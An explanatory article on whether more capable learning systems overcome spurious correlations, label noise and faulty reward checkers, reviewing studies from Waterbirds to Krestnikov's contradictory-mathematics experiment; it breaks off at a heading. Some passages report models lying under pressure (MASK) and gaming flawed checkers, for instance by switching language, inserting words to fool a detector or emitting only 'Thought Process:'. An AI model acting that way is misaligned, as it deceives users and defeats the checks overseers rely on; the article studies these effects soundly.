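# Do more capable learning systems avoid spurious correlations and unreliable sources?

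## What does it mean for a learning system to be wrong?

In machine learning, a program learns to do a task from examples, without a programmer spelling out the rules. Most current systems, from image classifiers to the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are layers of simple numerical units joined by connections of different strengths. Engineers call these strengths weights or parameters, and a large language model has many billions of them. Training sets them. The model makes a prediction for an example, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the recorded answer, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. After enough repetitions, the average loss over the examples is low, and the developers hope it will be low on new examples too.

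This procedure never compares the examples with the world. If the data contain a misleading pattern, a labelling mistake or a planted lie, the model can lower its loss by fitting those too. Researchers have long asked whether more capable systems overcome these faults or learn them more thoroughly, and they have found cases of both. The question is hard partly because "wrong", "believes" and "more capable" each have several meanings.

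### How a language model learns

A language model predicts the next piece of text. For example, after the words "New Orleans is in", a good model should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the algorithm feeds the model the opening of a passage and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

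Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the algorithm makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. Sometimes the reward comes from people who rate the answers. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

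These stages reward different things. Pretraining rewards accurately predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Human ratings reward what the raters like, and Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. Automatic checks reward correctness, but only in subjects where somebody can build the check.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

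Suppose we have 100 photographs of cows and 100 of camels. In 95 of the cow photographs the animal stands on grass, and in the other five it stands on sand. In 95 of the camel photographs the animal stands on sand, and in the other five it stands on grass. A classifier that uses only the background colour, labelling green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel", gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95%. It scores about 95% again on new photographs from the same source, but it labels a cow on a beach "camel".

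The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere because it does not depend on what makes the answer right. The green-or-beige rule is a shortcut, a learned decision rule that rests on a spurious correlation. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities to distinguish core features from spurious ones. A core feature, such as the animal's shape, is as common among cows in training as it will be later, whereas the probability of a spurious feature changes. The probability of grass given a cow, for example, is 0.95 in the training pictures and close to zero at the beach. The learner's evidence for telling the two features apart is the share of training examples in which they disagree, here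 5%. In the paper's artificial datasets, that share is between 2.5% and 10%.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-recognition service on photographs of cows. It labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but for cows by the sea it returned labels such as "water" and "beach". To measure the problem, they trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It misidentified 19% of the animals at camera sites it had seen in training and 41% at new sites in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal cut those rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new sites, so the scenery around the animals cannot account for the whole gap. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites.

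Training can produce a rule that uses the background and is right 95% of the time, even though the animal's shape would do better. One reason is that the background may be much easier to pick up. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), a set of simulated test problems, includes a version of the cow and camel case in which the background matches the animal 95%, 97% or 99% of the time, and the animal's own signal is a hundred times fainter than the background's. The ten exceptions still add to the loss, but a model can memorise those ten pictures and keep using the background for the rest.

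Ordinary testing will not expose this, because developers usually draw the test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three features distinguished them: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use how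 common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

The network could not have learned from the star and moon images which rule its makers intended. Being wrong, in this sense, means departing from an intention. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) similarly observes that researchers tend to call a correlation spurious when the features a model uses differ from those the developer considers relevant. An ecologist trying to identify a blurred animal at dusk, for example, might reasonably consider the habitat relevant. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, offer a test that depends less on anyone's purpose. They call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass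 varies by country, but the link between cows and cow-shaped animals does not. A learner could use that difference, provided the two countries' pictures have not been mixed together.

### Faults in the data

Every photograph in the cow example has the right label, yet the data still mislead the learning system. A spurious correlation is therefore a different problem from a mistake in the data.

Suppose instead that a tired labeller marks a few cows as camels, with no pattern to which ones. These are random errors. Nobody could predict them from the picture, so they don't reinforce one another. A labeller who thinks that every brown cow is a camel makes consistent errors, which follow a rule that a model can learn. Copying also produces consistent errors in text. A wrong date that a hundred websites took from one encyclopaedia entry is as predictable as a right one. Deliberate falsehoods are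 usually consistent too, since a person who wants a claim to spread will repeat it. When a model gives a false answer because people often write it, researchers call the answer an imitative falsehood.

Guarding against spurious correlations can make a learner more vulnerable to wrong labels, and vice versa. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) considers a collection in which 80% of the cow pictures show grass, and notes that this alone is enough to rule out grass as what makes a cow, since the cow itself should appear in every picture. But if some pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow, a learner that insists on features present in every example would begin to discard the cow along with the grass. A learner that tolerates exceptions can cope with the wrong labels but risks continuing to use grass as a shortcut.

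Language models have the same problem with true but lopsided data. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) treats spurious correlations and inaccuracies in the training text as separate causes of confident false answers.

### What a model "believes"

A base model, which has only been pretrained, will continue the opening of an astrology column with a forecast for Leo. The forecast may be an excellent prediction of what an astrologer would write, but it is little evidence of whether anything inside the model represents astrology as true or false, or of what a chatbot built on that model would tell a user who asked. What a model represents internally, what it predicts a writer would say and what it asserts to a user can differ, and people have called each of them the model's belief.

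For the internal sense, Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag in working out what to write. Researchers search for such tags with a probe, a small separate program that tries to recover the tag from the model's internal activity alone. Herrmann and Levinstein require any candidate tag to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. The last condition matters because, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues, a system can carry information in its internal states without those states being beliefs.

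Sceptics reply that a language model only predicts sequences of words and so believes nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and it produced humans who can track the truth in some matters. Predicting text well might likewise require a model to keep track of which claims are true. They consider this a reason to look for beliefs in language models, and accept that there may be none to find.

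The gap between belief and assertion is easier to measure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models about a fact in neutral terms, then gave them a reason to misstate it, such as writing on behalf of an employer with something to hide. They counted a lie when the statement under pressure contradicted the neutral answer. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with the accuracy of the neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but negatively with honesty (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty largely to design choices and fine-tuning, so the negative correlation doesn't establish that honesty generally falls with scale. Still, a benchmark of assertions and a benchmark of beliefs can rank the same models in opposite orders.

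Because internal tags are hard to find and a single assertion proves little, experimenters often settle for a behavioural definition of belief, under which a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true across many differently worded questions. This definition assumes nothing about consciousness. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) gives the example that a system that believes eagles are birds should say so however the question is phrased, and should also get the implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs. Small models of that period did poorly by this standard. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) reports that models of about 100 million parameters gave the same answer to two paraphrases 70% of the time on one dataset and 26% on another. Ren and colleagues asked each neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, added two indirect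 questions. They recorded no belief where the answers conflicted.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number between 0 and 1 could sum up a model's attitude to a case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For every case they gave each model 16 differently framed prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. With the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weak models were much harder to predict, and their decisions shifted when the same choice was framed as a bet.

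A model can be coherent in this way and still be wrong. If a capable model's answers are consistent with each other, a false belief will appear in all of them, and a user who rephrases the question as a check will get the same error again. We also don't know how widely the result applies, since Smolin and Wilder studied one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) similarly warns that consistency in question-answering may not generalise to other settings.

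### More capable in what respect?

Researchers use "scale" to mean the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation used in training. These may have different effects. A larger network can represent the shape of a cow in finer detail, but it also has more room to memorise the ten awkward photographs. More data from the same source keeps the proportion of exceptions the same. With 20,000 pictures instead of 200, there are 1,000 exceptions instead of ten, and the green-or-beige rule still scores 95%. The larger collection may still help, because a thousand exceptions are harder to memorise than ten. Pictures from new places would help more directly, by breaking the pattern. Geirhos and colleagues were doubtful about size alone, noting that even very large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

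Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and longer reasoning changes none of their parameters. The steps may bring out something the model already learned, such as that cows sometimes stand on beaches, or they may support a bad first guess. Smolin and Wilder sampled several stretches of reasoning about the same case from two models and found that roughly half the variation in the final probabilities depended on which stretch the model happened to write. A belief measured after reasoning therefore partly reflects that particular text, not just what the model learned.

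Further training does change the parameters, but its effect on errors depends on who or what provides the reward. Raters who share a misconception will reward it, and so will a teacher model that has it. In distillation, an inexpensive and now common form of fine-tuning, developers train one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, including its mistakes.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more data, while recent ones have come increasingly from further training and from extra computation at the time of use. An experiment that varied only the number of parameters is therefore less informative about today's systems than about those of 2020. Comparing one commercial release with the next makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one factor, because developers tend to change several at once and seldom publish the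 details.

A system with access to search can look up what it never learned or learned wrongly, but it then depends on the pages it finds. If five pages copied the same wrong date from one encyclopaedia entry, the system will seem to have good evidence for that date unless it can tell that the pages share a source.

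## Which errors in training data can a learner correct?

One simple argument for expecting a more capable learner to end up with truer beliefs is that wrong beliefs produce wrong predictions, which raise the loss, and training alters whatever raised the loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a well-known version in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He wrote that when you have a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". A question about the world has something close to a single right answer, so he expected even a simple training procedure to move a system towards it.

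Suppose a language model has learned that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1825. Its training text will eventually include a sentence such as "Napoleon died in 1821, six years after Waterloo". The model will give "after" a low probability, which raises the loss, and the training algorithm will adjust the parameters behind the mistake. A model that cannot compare dates would predict this sentence as well as any other, so its error would go uncorrected. More capable models should correct such errors more easily, because they can connect dates, ages and reigns, and many sentences about these will conflict with the 1825 date.

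Yudkowsky was drawing a contrast with goals, which he thought nothing would correct in the same way. A system that behaves well in every case training covers keeps a low loss, even if it behaves badly in other cases. But some mistaken beliefs also leave the loss low. The green-or-beige rule for cows and camels fails only on beaches, so a learner that never sees a beach makes no errors that would correct it.

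### A language model is graded on text

For a language model, what "hits back" is the next word of a document, whose writer may have been mistaken.

Suppose a fraction p of the documents about a disputed fact give the true answer, the rest give one false answer, and the surrounding text doesn't indicate which will follow. If the model gives the true answer probability q, its average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p, so the model with the lowest loss reproduces the proportions in the text. If 30% of the documents are right, that model assigns the true answer a probability of 30%. Even a model that could identify the true answer would lower its loss by predicting the false one wherever an author was about to give it.

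The Waterloo example works because many other texts bear on the date, whereas few bear on the birth year of a minor composer. If a hundred websites copied a wrong year from one encyclopaedia, learning that year may not make a model worse at predicting any sentence.

Human ratings have the same weakness. Yudkowsky, elsewhere in the MIRI list, described raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and concluded that the best prediction of what raters will approve includes their mistakes. A more capable learner will be better at predicting this. The self-correction argument holds for errors that make a learner's predictions worse, but not for mistakes that everyone repeats, because learning those improves its predictions.

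### Nine sources, or one source nine times

Mistakes are easier to overcome when different sources make different ones. Suppose nine people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when at least five of them are, which by the binomial distribution happens about 90% of the time. With 99 such people, the majority would almost never be wrong.

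If eight of nine people copy their answer from the ninth, who is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time. Ninety more copies would make the agreement look stronger without making the answer more likely to be right. In pretraining, each copy also adds to the loss as if it were independent evidence, and the model gets no list of who copied whom. It can discount the copies only if it has learned from other text which sources to trust.

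When a question has two possible answers, a majority vote among independent sources is less accurate than a single source if each source is usually wrong. If each of the nine sources is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time. If there are ten possible answers and the mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, each wrong answer gets less than 7% of the votes on average, so the right answer, with about 40%, usually wins.

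Whether language models' mistakes are independent matters because developers increasingly use models to grade and train other models. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and err independently, they will both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82% of questions by chance. A higher rate suggests shared errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure by counting two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and by using the probabilities the models give. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The models they tested are from early 2025 or before. The trend alone doesn't establish its cause, though training on much the same text is an obvious candidate.

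Shared errors affect how language models grade each other. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark free-text answers without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judge models favoured models that resembled them, and the preference remained after accounting for the accuracy of the graded models.

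*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges are worth about two independent votes. If two independent voters are each right 70% of the time and a coin toss settles ties, their combined verdict is also right 70% of the time (49% from cases where both are right, plus 21% from ties). On those figures, a panel of nine judges would be no more accurate than one.

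### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

The strongest evidence that learners can overcome mistakes comes from random errors, and much of it is older than today's language models. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits. For every correctly labeled image, they added 100 images with labels drawn at random from the ten digits. Some of the random labels were correct by chance, so out of every 101 images of a digit, about 11 had the correct label and about ten had each of the nine wrong ones. A four-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images, still identified 91% of new digits.

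Networks tolerated less dilution on harder tasks. With ten random labels for each correct one, a large network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, a network trained with five random labels for each correct one put the right category among its top five guesses 70% of the time. Larger networks tended to lose less accuracy than smaller ones. On the digits, the simplest network fell to 40% at a level of dilution where the convolutional network kept 91%, although the two differ in design as well as size.

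Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by what happens to the network's parameters during training. Each wrong label shifts them in some direction, but the shifts from many random labels roughly cancel out, leaving the small, steady shift from the correct labels. Accuracy fell more when correct examples were removed than when wrong ones were added, though adding wrong ones also raised the number of correct examples needed. With ten random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits to reach 90% accuracy. With fifty, it needed about 10,000.

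They also made the errors less random by gradually concentrating the wrong labels on one particular wrong digit, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its earlier level until that digit was almost as common a label as the right one. The correct answer needs to be more common than any single wrong answer, but it doesn't need a majority.

Suppose an example has the wrong label with probability η, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other K − 1 categories. The right label remains the most common as long as 1 − η > η/(K − 1), which rearranges to η < (K − 1)/K. A learner can therefore tolerate any error rate below 50% with two categories, and any below 90% with ten. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, at any error rate below that threshold, certain neural networks trained on such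 labels approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of training data grows without limit. The proof covers only errors spread evenly over all the wrong categories.

Language models seem to tolerate some kinds of noise too. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied the kind of garbled text that decoding errors leave in web pages. The loss on next-word prediction rose by much less than the share of garbled text in the data. Performance on later tasks could still suffer, since it doesn't depend on that loss alone. Garbled text is also an easy case, because it doesn't contradict anything else in the data.

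### When two rules fit the same examples

When errors are random, the correct answer is still the most common one in the data, so a learner can identify it. Other errors cannot be detected from the data, so even a more capable learner cannot correct them.

If two rules, A and B, give the same answer on every training example, the data cannot change the odds of A against B. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability under A to its probability under B. This ratio is one because the rules agree on every example. A million more examples from the same source would not change the odds either. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the rule.

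A neural network doesn't calculate these odds, but the same limit applies to it. Versions of the network that follow A have the same loss as versions that follow B, so the result of training depends on something other than the loss, such as which rule the network learns more easily. If every cow in the photographs stood on grass and every camel on sand, the ten exceptions in the earlier example would be gone, and only the network's own biases would determine whether it classified by the animal or the background.

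Facts in text can be unidentifiable in the same way. The websites may be right that the composer was born in 1712, or he may have been born in 1721 and everyone copied an encyclopaedia whose editor had swapped two digits. Either way, the same hundred web pages would exist, and a larger crawl would only find more copies. The learner needs a different kind of evidence, just as the cow classifier needs photographs from the beach. A parish register would settle the date, and a letter that mentions his age might.

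Disagreement between sources doesn't always help a learner correct errors. Suppose half the worked solutions in a textbook follow the correct rules of algebra and half consistently follow the same wrong rule. A reader with no other knowledge of algebra could see that there are two systems, but would have little reason to choose the correct one, because both are equally common and consistent.

### Krestnikov's experiment with contradictory mathematics

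In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) built that textbook and trained language models on it from scratch. The problems were multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation, with solutions written out step by step and checked by algebra software. In the main version, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In another, which he calls the standard corpus, each problem had only one solution, and half the solutions were again correct.

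The wrong solutions were of two main kinds. For random errors, a program altered one step in a plausible way. For example, 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might end at 2x + 11. For consistent errors, every problem of a given type used the same false rule, such as multiplying out a bracket as a(b + c) = ab + c, so anyone who knew the rule could predict the mistake. The first models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Krestnikov trained most of them four times from different random starting points.

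#### Measuring a preference for the correct answer

Krestnikov first measured the models' preference by showing them a problem with one correct and one wrong solution and counting how often the correct one had the higher probability. This was misleading because the correct solution can have the higher probability in every comparison even if a model only reproduces the proportions in its training text. If half the solutions in that text are correct and the rest are divided evenly among ten different wrong ones, such a model will give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%.

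His revised paper uses a share instead. For each problem he listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced, and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the listed wrong solutions].

Half the solutions in the text are correct, so the null value is a share of 50%, which a model would have if it reproduced the text's frequencies with no preference for the truth. A higher share means training has favoured the correct answers beyond their frequency. A lower share is harder to interpret, because a model that hasn't learned the arithmetic will also score low.

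#### What the models preferred

With random errors, the correct solution had a share of 59.0% at 86 million parameters. Under the old measure, it won 87.4% of comparisons in the same condition. So there is a preference for the truth, but it is much smaller than it first appeared. The standard corpus gave almost the same share at that size, 59.4%, but the two corpora gave different results at smaller sizes. On the standard corpus, the share was above 50% from 12 million parameters, while on the main corpus it was 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1% at the three smaller sizes. Of these sizes, Krestnikov therefore considers the preference established only at 86 million.

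With one consistent false rule, the share was about 50% at every size. Training gave the correct rule no advantage over the false one.

He then trained larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and varied how easily a model could predict the wrong answer. In the most informative version, the wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus an offset from a fixed table of ten numbers, chosen by the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. If the table's entry for 4 were 6, for instance, the answer given for 12 × 14 would be 174 instead of 168. A model can learn this pattern. In other versions, the offset depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or on all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned. He tested these models on problems they had not seen in training.

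| Wrong solutions in the training text | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4–99.0% |
| Random errors | 54.5–56.8% |
| Errors that depend on all the numbers in the problem | 53.2–56.1% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| Errors that depend on two or three digits (418 and 474 million parameters only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| Errors that depend on one digit | 43.1–44.7% |

The correct answer stayed above 50% with both kinds of error that the models could not predict, but fell below 50% with the kind they could learn most easily. Increasing model size from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters made little difference to any row, so larger models were about as likely to follow the false rule as smaller ones.

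The 43% to 45% figures don't mean that the models preferred the false answer. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that fit the pattern. The rest of the probability that the correct answer lost went to other wrong answers from the same family. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false system or had just become less sure of the correct one.

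#### Frequency and cross-checks

If a model learns a consistent false rule as readily as the truth, it should favor whichever is more common in the training data. With 40% of the training solutions correct and 60% following the false rules, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When only 20% were correct, the figure was 90%. Comparing pairs is a fair measure here because each problem has only one possible wrong solution, but it exaggerates the size of the preference because it records only which solution the model prefers, not by how much.

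Random errors did less damage, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies would give the correct solution a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36%.

Another of Krestnikov's results is relevant to Yudkowsky's argument, though suggestive at most. He added steps linking the consistently wrong problems to other kinds of calculation, so that a false result could clash with something else in the text, as in a small-scale version of the Waterloo case. At 3.5 million parameters, the models then preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs, up from 47%. The figures for larger models were lower, at 64% and 61%, but he never measured the share in this setting. In his other experiments, the older measure exaggerated the preference less as models grew, which could by itself produce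 such a decline.

#### How far to trust it

Krestnikov worked alone and without funding, and his paper includes no replication by another group. The largest models have about three billion parameters and were trained only briefly, on less than half the text. All the clean measurements come from formal mathematics, where one can list every possible wrong answer. He also tried Wikipedia paragraphs with names and places swapped. The models again showed no preference for the original text when the swaps were consistent, but random swaps allowed so many wrong versions that the result could not be interpreted. Network design may also matter, since an older type of model with 413 million parameters showed hardly any preference against random errors (51.2%).

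He also cannot explain one exception. In a separate experiment with a single false rule, constructed differently, the correct answer still received 62.6% at the smallest model size and 55.6% at 86 million parameters. A learner can therefore favor the correct answer even when the false rule is perfectly regular, and nobody yet knows which features of the rule determine this.

The paper's title reflects an explanation that Krestnikov has since largely withdrawn. In the first version, from March 2026, he argued that training favours whatever gives the shortest description of the data. One false rule is as short as the true one, but a collection of unrelated mistakes has to be stored item by item. If so, the preference for truth should rise steadily as the false system becomes more complicated. At first it seemed to, as the correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 88%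 when he increased the number of false rules from one to ten. When he recalculated the results with the share, the same increase in false rules produced a fall from 48% to 39%. The apparent rise had come from splitting the false probability among more wrong answers. He still offers compression as one interpretation of the difference between random and consistent errors, but no longer claims to have measured it. His evidence supports the narrower claim that the correct answer gains when the model can't predict the mistake.

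### When a strong model learns from a weak one

The models in Krestnikov's experiments start with no knowledge. A pretrained model already has a lot of knowledge about the subject before it learns from faulty labels, and that knowledge may provide evidence that some of the labels are wrong.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this by fine-tuning large pretrained models on answers from smaller, less accurate ones. The tasks included language puzzles, chess problems and predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer. Larger pretrained models repeated the smaller models' mistakes less often, even though they have more capacity to copy them. This is some of the best evidence that capability protects a learner from errors in its data.

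The protection wore off during training. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall before it had gone through the data once, as it learned the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's full potential, but finding that moment required the true answers. The experimenters note that a student trained only to match the teacher's labels should imitate the teacher perfectly if it has unlimited data. They reduced the copying, mainly where the teacher was wrong, by adding a term to the loss that encouraged the student to make confident predictions even when these contradicted the teacher.

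In early experiments with different kinds of mistake, the students did better when the teacher's errors were hard to imitate. Here too, whether an error survives seems to depend on how predictable it is. The paper points out that its results may therefore be too optimistic. The large models had not been trained to imitate small models, so the small models' mistakes were unfamiliar to them. Human mistakes are common in the large models' pretraining text, so a future system that learns from human labels may be able to reproduce them very easily.

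### When the errors are in the checker

Developers use automatic checks to reward answers in mathematics and programming, which brings training closer to a test against reality. Checkers also make mistakes, however. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, so it can find wrong answers that a checker accepts and repeat them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and corrupted the answer checker in controlled ways. Moderate amounts of random error slowed learning but had little effect on the final accuracy. Consistently rejecting certain correct answers also did surprisingly little harm. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repeated English words that confused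 the language detector. Both then improved at the sums.

Consistently accepting wrong answers was much worse. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's final accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with a checker that accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted anything containing "python". The two words had such different effects because a model that began with "Certainly" usually went on to do sensible arithmetic, but with "python" it wrote imitation computer code and made up the output.

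The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how well the models did. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a set distance above or below the right one. When Egashira and colleagues allowed the same distance on only one side, the checker made fewer mistakes but the models did worse, apparently because they learned from the one-sided errors to guess consistently too high or too low.

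A little reliable evidence can undo some of the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker at one step in ten, the models that had been stuck mostly recovered, but those that had collapsed needed it at every second step to recover. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger word and also learned to solve the problem.

After surveying 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their frequency, but they think random errors can still do harm. Simple theory multiplies the strength of the learning signal by 1 − (rate of false acceptances) − (rate of false rejections), and predicts that learning will slow but continue as long as this factor is above zero. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards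 were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the factor was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed, as it always is in practice.

The checkers that developers use sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a checker that compared answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers, often because of their format, and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones on the same problems. Larger language-model checkers were not reliably harder to fool. In one training run, the checker tended to approve any response that opened as if it were about to reason, and by the end 94% of the trained model's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:".

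## Do larger image models stop relying on spurious correlations?

Larger networks are better both at recognising a cow by its shape and at memorising the few photographs with misleading backgrounds. Around 2020, researchers reached apparently opposite conclusions about which of these matters more as networks grow, mostly from experiments on a small set of edited bird photographs.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

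Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds collection by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the matching background. The exceptions are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

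A ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, was first trained on ImageNet photographs and then on the bird pictures. It classified 97.3% of new pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group, waterbirds on land. That group makes up just 1.2% of the pictures, so getting 40% of it wrong lowers the average by only about half a percentage point.

The second test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network has to classify a person's hair as blond or dark, and gender is the spurious feature, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. On new pictures, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. On the training pictures, accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, so the network had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

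### When larger networks did worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the network in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example.

They reweighted the training examples so that each group counted equally, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss. One waterbird on land therefore counted about 62 times as much as one landbird on land. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. As they made the network up to 96 times wider, its average accuracy improved, but its worst-group accuracy fell below 40%. For Waterbirds, they fed the output of a fixed, pretrained network into a simple classifier and varied the number of features the classifier could use. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with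 90 features. No classifier large enough to fit all the training data did better than 57.6%.

Their explanation is that training a large network favours the rule that leaves fewer pictures to memorise. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training pictures have the wrong background, and that in 200 others the bird is too blurred to recognise. To get every training picture right, a network that uses the background must memorise 50 pictures, whereas one that uses the bird must memorise 200. Memorising takes large weights, and training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so a large network ends up using the background. A small network cannot memorise enough pictures to do this. Because the pictures with the wrong background count so heavily in training, it does best by using the bird.

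They prove a version of this for a simplified linear model. Let n be the number of training examples, m the number of exceptions, and s the strength of the random detail that lets the model tell one example from another. The squared size of the weights, ‖w‖², then has these limits:

- some solution that ignores the bird has ‖w‖² ≤ a + b·m/s;
- every solution that ignores the background has ‖w‖² ≥ c·n/s.

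Here a, b and c are constants. The penalty for using the background grows with the number of exceptions, while the penalty for using the bird grows with the size of the whole dataset. If exceptions are rare enough, using the background carries the smaller penalty. The theorem covers only very rare exceptions, at most about one example in 2,000, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds, but simulations showed the same pattern with one exception in ten examples. Larger models did worse only when exceptions were rare and the spurious feature was also the clearer signal.

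Reweighting fails in a large network because the network soon fits every training example. Each example then has almost no loss, so multiplying that loss by 62 changes little. Discarding data worked better. Sagawa and colleagues removed CelebA pictures until all four groups were the same size, which left only 3.4% of the collection. A large network trained on the remaining pictures reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, and its average accuracy was about the same as that of the small network trained on the full collection. With equal groups, larger networks did better both on the worst group and on average.

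### When larger networks did no worse

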